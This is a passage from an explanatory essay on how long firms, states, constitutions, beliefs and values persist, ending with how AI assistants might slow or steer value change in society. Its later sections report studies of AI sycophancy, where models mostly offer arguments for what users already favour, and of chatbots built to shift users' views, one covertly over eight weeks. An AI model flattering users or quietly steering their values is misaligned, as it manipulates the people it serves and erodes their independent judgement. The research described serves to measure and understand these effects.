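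Automation can also favour large firms that use it without making it. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang; working paper 2022, journal version 2025) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to use robots. Large firms can afford this cost more easily, so they automate more, become more productive and grow larger. The effect may be weaker for AI that firms can rent by the hour or the word, because a small firm can start using it without a large investment.

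Even rapid turnover among leading firms may leave the structure of a market unchanged. Aghion and Howitt's model is an extreme example. In the version with more productive researchers, half of all leaders are replaced in under four years, but there is always exactly one leader, and everybody buys from it. The largest 1% of US corporations have held a growing share of corporate assets for about a century, although many of the companies in that group have changed. In AI, every new lab that reaches the frontier needs chips and data centres, so competition between labs can make their suppliers richer whichever lab wins.

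Replacing a dominant firm may take government pressure rather than a better competitor. An MIT Technology Review essay describes how US antitrust authorities forced Bell Labs to license the transistor widely, which created the semiconductor industry. Similar pressure led IBM to sell software separately from its computers, which gave rise to an independent software industry. Both companies were still in business when the government intervened.

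## How long have states, constitutions and beliefs lasted so far?

Leading firms rarely keep their position for more than a few decades, but some states have lasted for centuries and some religions for millennia. Researchers have estimated hazard rates for hundreds of states and constitutions, though the estimates depend partly on what counts as an ending.

### Empires and states

In 2011 the network scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, using approximate dates collected by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and old empires were as likely to end in a given year as young ones. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires from the last five thousand years, with an average lifespan of 298 years and a half-life of about 207 years.

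At that rate, an empire has a 3.5% chance of reaching 1,000 years, so about six of the 168 should have done so. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all did, so empires this old are about as common as we would expect from chance alone. The two longest-lived, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran, are harder to explain. Each lasted around 2,000 years, and the chance of even one empire in 168 lasting that long is only about 1 in 5. But the Pandyans spent long periods under other rulers, so they could also count as several states with the same name.

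Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and reached a different conclusion. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries, then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and exploitative institutions may gradually weaken states. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China.

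Whether a state's risk of ending rises with age makes a big difference to its chance of lasting 1,000 years. Suppose the yearly risk rises steadily from zero to 0.75% over 200 years and then stays there. The state's half-life is about 190 years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.1%. If the yearly risk were constant and the half-life were the same, the chance would be 2.7%.

Neither pattern suggests that states become more secure with age. Vaupel and Yashin described how the average risk in a group can fall as its fragile members drop out. This doesn't happen with states, so either they differ little in sturdiness or the sturdy ones also weaken over time.

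Many of the endings in these data were changes short of collapse. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), which Scheffer and colleagues used, counts a state as ended when its form, function or sovereignty changes significantly. Such a change could be the collapse of every institution, Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Kemp also left out 30 cases because their dates or status as states were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam and Venice, are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires.

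How long imperial rule lasted in China depends on whether one measures reigns, dynasties or the office of emperor. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that emperors' reigns had a half-life of ten years throughout 221 BCE to 1911. Dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years, while the office of emperor lasted over 2,100 years, despite periods of division. Emperors defended the office with armies, so it is an example of hard lock-in.

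### Written constitutions

Most constitutions end much sooner than states. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tracked 792 national constitutions between 1789 and 2006. The paper counts a constitution as ended when a country formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. It estimates that half end within 18 years and only 19% last 50 years.

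According to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a book extract published by I-CONnect, a constitution's risk of ending is highest at around age 15 and falls to about 2% a year by age 50. If the risk stayed at 2%, about one constitution in a billion would last 1,000 years. It might keep falling, but there are too few old constitutions to tell. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years, though many of the others had been enacted less than a century earlier.

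Forecasts for the US Constitution, in force since 1789, therefore vary enormously. Its chance of lasting another thousand years is about 1 in 500 million if its hazard stays at 2% a year, but 19% if its hazard is one divided by its age, as in Ord's example.

| Researchers | Cases | What counts as an ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | The end date in Taagepera's data | About 150 years | 1% |
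| Ciliberti | 168 empires | The end of the empire or, in China, of the dynasty | About 207 years | 3.5% |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states | A major change of form, function, rulers or sovereignty | About 190 years in the example above | 0.1% in the example above |
| Elkins and colleagues | 792 constitutions | Suspension, or replacement outside the amendment procedure | About 18 years | 1 in a billion if the hazard stays at 2% after age 50 |

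A constitution can also be formally replaced while much of its content survives. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutions and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced. A change called an amendment can also be larger than one called a new constitution. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution through amendments, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

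### Did the long-lived traditions stay the same?

Change often helps an institution last. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and is the second oldest in the world, and *Constitutional amendments worldwide* (Shah, 2024) reports that legislators have altered it 316 times. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

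Religions have also changed a great deal while keeping the same name. Judaism once centred on animal sacrifice at the Temple in Jerusalem. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, rabbis reorganised the religion around prayer, study and law. Brahmins have preserved the wording of the Vedas for roughly 3,000 years by memorising them syllable by syllable, but few Hindus now perform the sacrifices that the hymns accompanied.

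A legal tradition can come back after people stop using it. The emperor Justinian had Roman law compiled in the sixth century, and most of western Europe then neglected the compilation for about 500 years. Scholars in Bologna revived it by choice around 1100, and courts in parts of Germany still enforced Roman law until 1900.

Scripts are some of the longest-lived conventions. Chinese characters have been in continuous use for over 3,000 years, though their shapes have changed so much that modern readers need training to read the earliest ones. Egyptians wrote in hieroglyphs for about 3,500 years. By the end, only temple priests could read and teach them, so the script died out as the temples closed.

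Force helped many of these traditions. Christianity became the Roman Empire's official religion in 380, and European rulers punished heresy for more than a thousand years afterwards. But Christianity had already spread for three centuries without the state's support. Zoroastrianism was Persia's state religion until the Arab conquest in the seventh century. It then lost most of its followers, but small communities in Iran and India still practise it. Jews kept their religion for most of the last 2,000 years without a state, although their communities could punish or expel members. Force seems to have affected how many people followed a religion more than whether it survived.

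Governments have also tried to end old conventions, with mixed success. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793, and the Soviet Union tried five-day and six-day weeks from 1929. Both returned to the seven-day week within 13 years. But Turkey's 1928 switch from the Arabic script to a Latin alphabet took only months and lasted. Most Turks couldn't read, so they had nothing to relearn, whereas the seven-day week was part of nearly everybody's work and worship.

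### Attitudes that outlive their causes

During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2012 that these towns were more antisemitic than other towns almost six centuries later. They measured antisemitism by attacks on Jews in the 1920s, votes for the Nazi Party, deportations, and letters to a Nazi newspaper. The link was weaker in cities with more trade or immigration.

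Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found something similar in a 2011 study of Africa. People whose ethnic groups had lost more members to the slave trade were less trusting in modern surveys, even of their relatives and neighbours. Nunn and Wantchekon attributed most of the effect to beliefs and norms that people carry with them rather than to the places where they live. If both studies are right, attitudes can persist without enforcement for centuries after the events that produced them.

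The economist Morgan Kelly objects in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many such findings may be coincidences of geography. Kelly imagines a map on which height represents income. Rich places tend to have rich neighbours, so the map has broad hills and valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have them too, and the hills on the two maps will often line up by chance. Standard statistical tests overstate the evidence because they treat each town as a separate case, even though neighbouring towns are largely alike.

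Kelly tested this by generating pairs of unrelated variables at 200 random points in a square. When the correlation between points faded over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the pairs appeared to have a statistically significant relationship, when only 5% should have. Müller and Watson (2024) also found in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* that strong spatial dependence produces spurious results, even with the usual corrections.

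*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), which has the same title as Kelly's earlier paper, retested a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. The retests removed broad geographical trends and divided the observations into a few large regions. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

The findings on antisemitism and mistrust both held up under simple controls for geography, but neither passed the full test. The p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real link, was 0.07 for antisemitism and 0.58 for mistrust.

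One reasonable reply to this criticism is that the full test is demanding. With four regions, a result that would normally just reach the 5% level gets a p-value of 0.14, so a p-value of 0.07 is still some evidence of a link. The original studies also had other evidence. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others nearby, and Nunn and Wantchekon found that distance from the coast predicts trust in Africa but not in parts of Asia that the slave trade didn't reach. Conley and Kelly themselves say that failing their test doesn't disprove a study, because the data may be too weak to reveal a real effect.

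The evidence that antisemitism persisted therefore looks stronger than the evidence that mistrust did, at least on this test. But both studies measure differences between groups or places. A town could remain more antisemitic than its neighbours for six centuries while attitudes in all of them changed a great deal.

### What history can say about a million years

The oldest traditions may have survived by chance, so their age alone does not prove that they are unusually durable. If 10,000 ancient cults each had a half-life of 200 years, about ten would still exist after 2,000 years, even if they had no special strengths. To tell whether today's old religions are unusually durable, historians would need to know how many others began and failed, but most small cults left no records.

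The surviving records also contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Chinese dynasties copied their predecessors' institutions, and countries borrow from one another's constitutions. States can also fall together, as several did around the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age. A few hundred cases may therefore provide no more evidence than a far smaller number of unrelated ones.

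Even perfect records would be too short to confirm that an institution has even odds of lasting a million years. Those odds require a hazard of 7 in 10 million per year. If nothing ends during N years of observation, statisticians can be 95% confident that the hazard is below about 3/N per year, so confirming a hazard that low would take some 4.3 million years of observation with no endings. This is equivalent to about 870 independent institutions all surviving from the invention of writing, some 5,000 years ago, until today. The lifespans of Ciliberti's 168 empires add up to only about 50,000 years.

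History gives strong evidence that anything that keeps failing at the rate of past empires or constitutions won't last a million years. It gives much weaker evidence about religions, scripts and other traditions that can survive the fall of a state, because the oldest are only a few thousand years old and some have not yet ended. It also can't rule out a new kind of arrangement with a much lower failure rate, because all of the cases come from societies in which people died within about a century and had to teach their beliefs to others.

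## Does the replacement of generations wear down old ideas?

A belief can outlast the people who hold it only if new people adopt it. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. If that is true of beliefs in general, death limits how long people can stay locked into an idea.

A population's views can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. A cohort is everyone born in the same period.

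### Changed minds or changed people?

Suppose a country has three equally large adult cohorts, and a survey asks whether shops should open on Sundays.

| Cohort | Support in 2000 | Support in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1920–39 | 10% | (dead) |
| Born 1940–59 | 30% | 36% |
| Born 1960–79 | 50% | 56% |
| Born 1980–99 | (too young) | 76% |
| All adults | 30% | 56% |

Support rose by 26 points. It rose by 6 points in each of the two cohorts that answered both times, so changed minds account for about 6 points of the rise. The other 20 came from the youngest cohort replacing the oldest.

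Real surveys cover dozens of birth years, so researchers use a regression instead. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) analysed 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. The share of respondents who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

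Between 2002 and 2018, acceptance rose by 1.31 points a year among people born in the same year, so changed minds contributed 21.0 points over the 16 years. Acceptance was also 0.56 points higher for each later year of birth, and the average respondent's birth year moved forward by about 14.6 years, so generational replacement contributed 8.2 points. These add up to slightly more than the total change because the method fits straight lines to an uneven trend.

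| Period | Total change | From changed minds | From cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 points | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 points | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 points | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Opinion barely moved before 1991, but only because two trends cancelled out. More tolerant cohorts were entering the population while the people already in it became less tolerant. The method can't fully separate these causes, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. If people's views shift as they get older, some of that shift is counted as cohort replacement and some as change among people already in the population.

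Replacement is slow even when the generations disagree strongly. At the 2002–2018 rate of about half a percentage point a year, support for a view would take a century to fall from 75% to 25%. But replacement alone can change public opinion. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, including 55% of those born before 1928 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, although views within each cohort had barely changed, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*.

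### Do adults change their minds for good?

A cohort's average can stay the same while its members change their minds in opposite directions. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) checks for this using surveys from between 2006 and 2014 that asked each adult the same questions three times over four years.

They compared two models. In the active updating model, you start from your last answer and adjust it in response to new experiences, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model, you have a fixed tendency and your answers vary around it. Suppose you say "yes" in the first survey and "no" in the second. If the active updating model is right, "no" is the better guess for the third. If the settled dispositions model is right, your first answer is as good a guide as your second.

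For example, 2,259 people answered in all three surveys whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second surveys, 257 of them changed their answer. If they were all wavering, about 129 would have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

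Most of the 183 questions and scales gave similar results. About 40% showed no sign of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of people. Where age made a difference, people under 30 usually showed more lasting change. The six questions on gay rights were an exception, as all of them showed signs of lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana also grew quickly in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

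These figures probably understate how much adults change. The method doesn't count shifts that move everyone the same way, and even a small chance of change adds up over a lifetime. If each adult had a 1% chance of a lasting change every two years, about a quarter would change at least once in 60 years. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that early experience has a strong, lasting influence, but that people can still change after major life events.

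The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people largely keep the priorities they form while growing up. In his view, people who grow up in prosperity and peace care more about self-expression and having a say, while people who grow up poor or in danger care more about order and economic security. On this theory, the post-war boom would change Western values over several decades, as the generations who remembered depression and war died.

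Opinion on same-sex relations moved too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. One possible reason is that the subject became impossible to avoid as more gay people came out, politicians changed sides and states began to allow same-sex marriage. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 questions across eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Large changes were uncommon, and views on subjects that people find hard to discuss changed more through replacement. This may be because people who never talk about a subject seldom hear a reason to reconsider it.

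### Testing Planck's claim

Planck claimed both that established scientists resist new ideas and that their deaths let those ideas gain acceptance. Earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a major new theory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested how such deaths affect everyday research.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by other scientists rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The number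 of papers by other scientists that ranked among the most cited 1% rose by 38%.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They were not necessarily young, so a field can change direction after a death without a new generation of scientists. They worked on the field's central topics using newer ideas from elsewhere, but did not overthrow its accepted beliefs.

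The stars had rarely kept outsiders out by blocking their grants or papers. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award US government health research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, which makes this a case of soft lock-in. A leading scientist who never died might discourage outsiders indefinitely.

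A star's influence can also continue after their death. Among the more eminent half of stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% after the star's death in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on grant panels. These papers didn't measurably rise in subfields where more collaborators had sat on panels, though there were too few such subfields to be confident of the difference.

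### Why the young often agree with the old

Generational turnover doesn't change opinion if the young adopt the views of the old. Nearly all Americans think extramarital sex is wrong. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, finds that the percentage has barely changed in over 50 years, although most people who were adults in the early 1970s have died. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between American generations. Opinion on abortion has moved in both directions since the 1980s, but generational turnover has contributed little to these changes.

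*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how parents and society pass on such views. Suppose there are two faiths, A and B, and each parent has one child. A parent of faith A passes it on with probability τ_A, and a parent of faith B with probability τ_B. Otherwise the child copies a randomly chosen adult, such as a teacher. The share of people with faith A, q, changes each generation by q × (1 − q) × (τ_A − τ_B).

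If these probabilities are fixed, the faith with the higher probability eventually takes over completely, but this can take a long time. If τ_A is 0.5 and τ_B is 0.4, faith A needs about 44 generations, or more than a thousand years, to grow from 10% of the population to 90%.

But parents can choose how hard to try. In the model, parents judge their children's lives by their own values, so they want their children to share their faith. Trying takes time and money, which are wasted if the child would have picked up the same faith from society anyway. With a standard cost formula, the best choice is τ_A = (1 − q) × V_A, where V_A measures how much parents of faith A mind if their child joins the other faith. Parents therefore try harder when their faith is rarer. In the table, V_A is 0.6 and V_B is 0.3.

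| Share with faith A | Chance that an A parent passes it on directly | Chance that a B parent passes it on directly | Change in A's share in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 3% | +4.6 points |
| 40% | 36% | 12% | +5.8 points |
| 67% | 20% | 20% | none |
| 90% | 6% | 27% | −1.9 points |

The shares settle where both groups succeed equally often, at q = V_A/(V_A + V_B), which is two thirds here. The starting shares make no difference unless one faith is missing. Neither faith dies out in this model, so the division between them lasts forever. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, point to strong evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations.

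This result depends on minorities trying harder to pass on their traits. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, note that if parents try harder when their trait is common, the population tends towards uniformity. Views also converge if children blend what they learn. If every child ends up halfway between their parent's view and the average, differences between families halve each generation, as income advantages do when the intergenerational elasticity is 0.5.

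As generations replace each other, a majority belief can disappear within a century or two, but only if something besides the people who hold it keeps influencing the young. In Inglehart's account, that influence was growing up in prosperity. Where parents, teachers and friends all hold the same view, each generation can pass it on almost unchanged.

### If AI helps to bring up children

Children now also learn from AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, found the same year that 72% had tried an AI companion.

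A small change to the model of the two faiths shows why this could matter. Suppose faith A is very rare and its parents pass it on to 60% of their children. In the original model, each adult of faith A also wins over about one child from the majority on average, because majority parents make little effort to prevent it, so the minority grows by 60% in a generation.

Now suppose that children who would have copied a random adult sometimes copy an AI instead, and that the AIs only ever express faith B. If these children copy an AI 80% of the time, each adult of faith A wins over only 0.2 children, and the minority shrinks by a fifth every generation. After ten generations, almost 90% of it is gone. In this example, the minority can survive only if these children copy AIs less than 60% of the time. Children seldom meet anyone outside their family who holds faith A, even though nobody has banned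 it.

AI could equally speed up change. An AI tutor that discussed many faiths fairly would introduce children to ideas that nobody around them held, as libraries and universities already do. The effect depends on where the AI's values come from. If developers keep training new models to express the values of today's adults, children will learn those values from their tutors as well as their parents, and generational turnover will do less to wear those values down.

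The surveys measure how many teenagers use AI, but not how much it shapes their values. The first children to grow up with chatbots are still young, so it will be years before researchers can compare them as adults with earlier cohorts.

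## Could AI assistants slow the change of values without anyone intending it?

Adults take advice from AI too, and an assistant that remembers its users might keep giving advice that suits their old values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society in which everyone has such an assistant.

Suppose a city is getting steadily safer, so the sensible age for letting children walk to school alone keeps falling. Parents' views change too, because they see the streets for themselves and talk to other parents. But each parent's assistant bases its suggestions on how cautious that parent used to be, which slows the change in their views even though nobody intends it to.

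### How far values fall behind

Let V be a parent's view, E the view that would suit the city today, and M the assistant's picture of the parent's view. Each month, experience moves V towards E by a fraction w of the gap between them, and the assistant pulls V towards M by a fraction a of that gap. The assistant also updates its picture, moving M towards V by a fraction u. Other parents matter too, but the researchers prove that if everyone faces the same conditions, people's influence on one another cancels out in the average. The average view then follows two equations:

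change in V = a × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = u × (V − M)

If E moves at a constant speed v, the gaps eventually stop growing, and V and M also move at speed v. The second equation then gives V − M = v/u, so the assistant pulls the parent's view back by a × v/u each month. Experience must offset that pull and still move the view forward by v, so w × (E − V) = v + a × v/u. The parent's view therefore trails the city by v(1 + a/u)/w, which is the paper's formula.

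The table uses w = 0.1 and a = 0.3.

| Assistant | How far parents' views trail the city | Speed at which their views change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | Same as the city |
| Updates its picture by 30% a month | 20 months | Same as the city |
| Updates its picture by 5% a month | 70 months | Same as the city |
| Never updates its picture | Further every month | A quarter of the city's |

In the third row, the lag is seven times what it would be without an assistant, but parents still change their minds as fast as the city does, five years behind it. They fall further and further behind only if the assistant never updates, because it then keeps pulling them towards the same old view. In that case, they change at w/(a + w) of the city's speed, which is 0.1/0.4, or a quarter.

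Today's assistants seem bad at noticing that their users have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell when something they remembered about a user was out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model handled only 55.2% of the questions correctly. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems and found none that both kept the facts that were still true and replaced the ones that had changed. These tests mostly cover circumstances, habits and preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

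### Sudden changes and possible remedies

The DeepMind researchers also simulated 1,000 users with assistants and suddenly changed the environment. The stronger the assistants' pull, the longer the simulated users took to adapt. Recovery times rose sharply when a was above 0.25 and u was below 0.1.

In the parents' example, if the city suddenly banned cars from its main roads, parents without assistants would close 90% of the gap in about two years, while parents with the assistants in the third row would take about 15 years.

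In one simulation of an extreme shock, users with strongly influential assistants were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. They kept using their assistants because people in this model judge an assistant by how well it matches them, and the users and their assistants were out of date in the same way. The paper describes these users as trapped, but it also proves that the effects of any single shock eventually fade. At the model's default settings, their gap would halve about every 90 steps, so the run was too short to show much of the recovery.

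One remedy the researchers tested weakens the assistant's pull whenever the user is far behind the environment. This helped at first, but the assistant kept its old picture of the user, which later pulled the user back. The remedy worked better when the assistant also updated its picture faster during the change.

Both versions require the assistant to know E, which nobody can look up in a real city. The model also assumes that moving towards E is good. The researchers acknowledge that society might instead be drifting towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, in which case a slow assistant could be useful. An assistant that relaxed its pull only when it approved of the change would be steering its users' values. Updating faster at all times requires no such judgement and cuts the lag in the table from 70 months to 20, though the researchers warn that rapid updates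 could make the system swing back and forth.

### From a delay to a standstill

In the basic model, assistants that keep updating delay changes in values by a fixed amount, however long the model runs. The delay can become a permanent slowdown if the environment depends on people's values.

Suppose the council builds safe crossings only when parents want their children to walk. The long-run speed of change is then v/(1 + (k/w)(1 + a/u)), where k measures how strongly the environment follows the average view. With k = 0.1, the city and its parents change at half of speed v without assistants, and at an eighth of v with assistants that update by 5% a month. The researchers call this "double stagnation". If the assistants never updated, change would stop.

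Change also slows if people rely on their assistants to learn about the world. If half of what parents learned about the city came through the assistant's picture of their old views, the lag would grow from 70 months to 160. If all of it did, their views would stop changing, even if the assistant kept updating.

A developer can also give every assistant the same fixed values. The paper analyses this case for an unchanging environment, where the shared values draw different groups towards the developer's position. If the environment is changing, the same equations imply a lasting slowdown. If the assistants in the third row were pulled towards the developer's values as strongly as towards their users' current ones, parents' views would change at 40% of the city's speed. The slowdown would last until the developer revised the values, as Anthropic did when it published a new constitution for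 its Claude models in January 2026.

None of these results covers a thousand years. Nobody is born or dies in the simulations, so the researchers consider the simulations reasonable only within a generation. When people die, their assistants' memory of their old views stops mattering, and a child's first assistant has no old views to remember. A developer's fixed values could influence every new generation, so they are a more plausible cause of very long entrenchment than personalisation is.

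### When AI learns from the people it advises

An AI that learns from its users can also repeat their opinions back to them as if they were new evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could leave a whole population certain of something false.

In one mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from repeated, imprecise measurements. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates and passes the overconfidence on to everyone.

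Whether this feedback makes early errors permanent depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are n people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of p, and each person gives the AI's a weight of q, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the circulating confidence by n × p × q. If that number is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they never correct the errors in the early measurements. With 100 people, the number is 4 if both weights are 0.2, but only 0.25 if both are 0.05, in which case everyone eventually reaches the truth.

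This lock-in is permanent in the model, but "false" means only that the estimate isn't exactly right. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the estimate would typically be off by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. The result is more worrying if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, because later evidence can't correct the error.

The lock-in also lasts only as long as people keep trusting the AI. If they cut the weight they gave it from 0.2 to 0.0125, the circulating confidence would shrink by three quarters on each round trip, and beliefs would again follow the measurements. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from humans could also work against lock-in, but they leave open how these would interact with the loop.

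They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions on topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

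### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real life using WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and measured how closely related they were, focusing on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, though the result for one date depended on how the researchers measured diversity. When they followed heavy users individually, new versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The researchers describe their evidence as "partially supporting the hypothesis"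 and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean a narrower range of values, since people could talk only about abortion and still disagree about it completely.

WildChat's users may be unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that it heavily overrepresents expert users and contains many automated requests. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, while the user population changed about three times as much, mainly because the newcomers were different. A fall in WildChat's overall diversity could likewise come from new users, so the weaker results for individuals matter more.

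A new model can also lead people to experiment more. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users settled into fixed ways of phrasing their requests within a few conversations, but started experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study measured phrasing, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about topics.

### Do assistants preserve people's views or change them?

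The DeepMind model assumes that assistants pull people back towards the values they used to hold. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, could cause this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that an AI can make people certain of a guess on very little evidence by showing them only examples that fit it.

But sycophantic advice can change people's minds. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

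This is evidence against the kind of anchoring in the DeepMind model, at least for single decisions. It fits better with Qiu and colleagues' concern about falling diversity, though some of the convergence was probably learning, because people's answers also became more accurate when there was a right answer. Switching to another company's assistant may not add much variety, since *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that AI models' answers to open-ended prompts have grown more alike over time.

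An AI that tries to persuade people can shift even settled beliefs. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. On a nine-point scale, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings often move towards the middle anyway when people answer again, but the researchers report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation.

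The effect is much smaller if the AI has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some voters, it quietly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had a single openly persuasive conversation. The topic never came up for 40% of those with the covertly persuasive chatbot, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to encourage it.

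So companies may find it hard to change users' values secretly, and assistants may have equally little influence on values that people rarely discuss with them. Velez and colleagues didn't test an assistant that reflected people's own former views in everything it did. Such an assistant might have more influence, but if its influence were also weak, the delay would be short. With a = 0.01 instead of 0.3, the parents whose assistants update by 5% a month would trail the city by 12 months instead of 70.

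## What if people stop dying, invention runs out or values can be copied exactly?

An AI assistant's picture of its user stops mattering when the user dies, and every arrangement so far has had to survive interruptions like this. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove the main causes of past upheaval. MacAskill makes a similar argument in the Forethought essay. If they are right, the short duration of past empires is a poor guide to how long future arrangements will last.

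### Why arrangements have ended so far

| Cause of change | What could remove it | Would anyone have to enforce this? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | An end to ageing, or AI minds that don't age | No |
| Children who disagree with their parents | Choosing the values of new people and AIs | No, if everyone who creates them chooses similar values |
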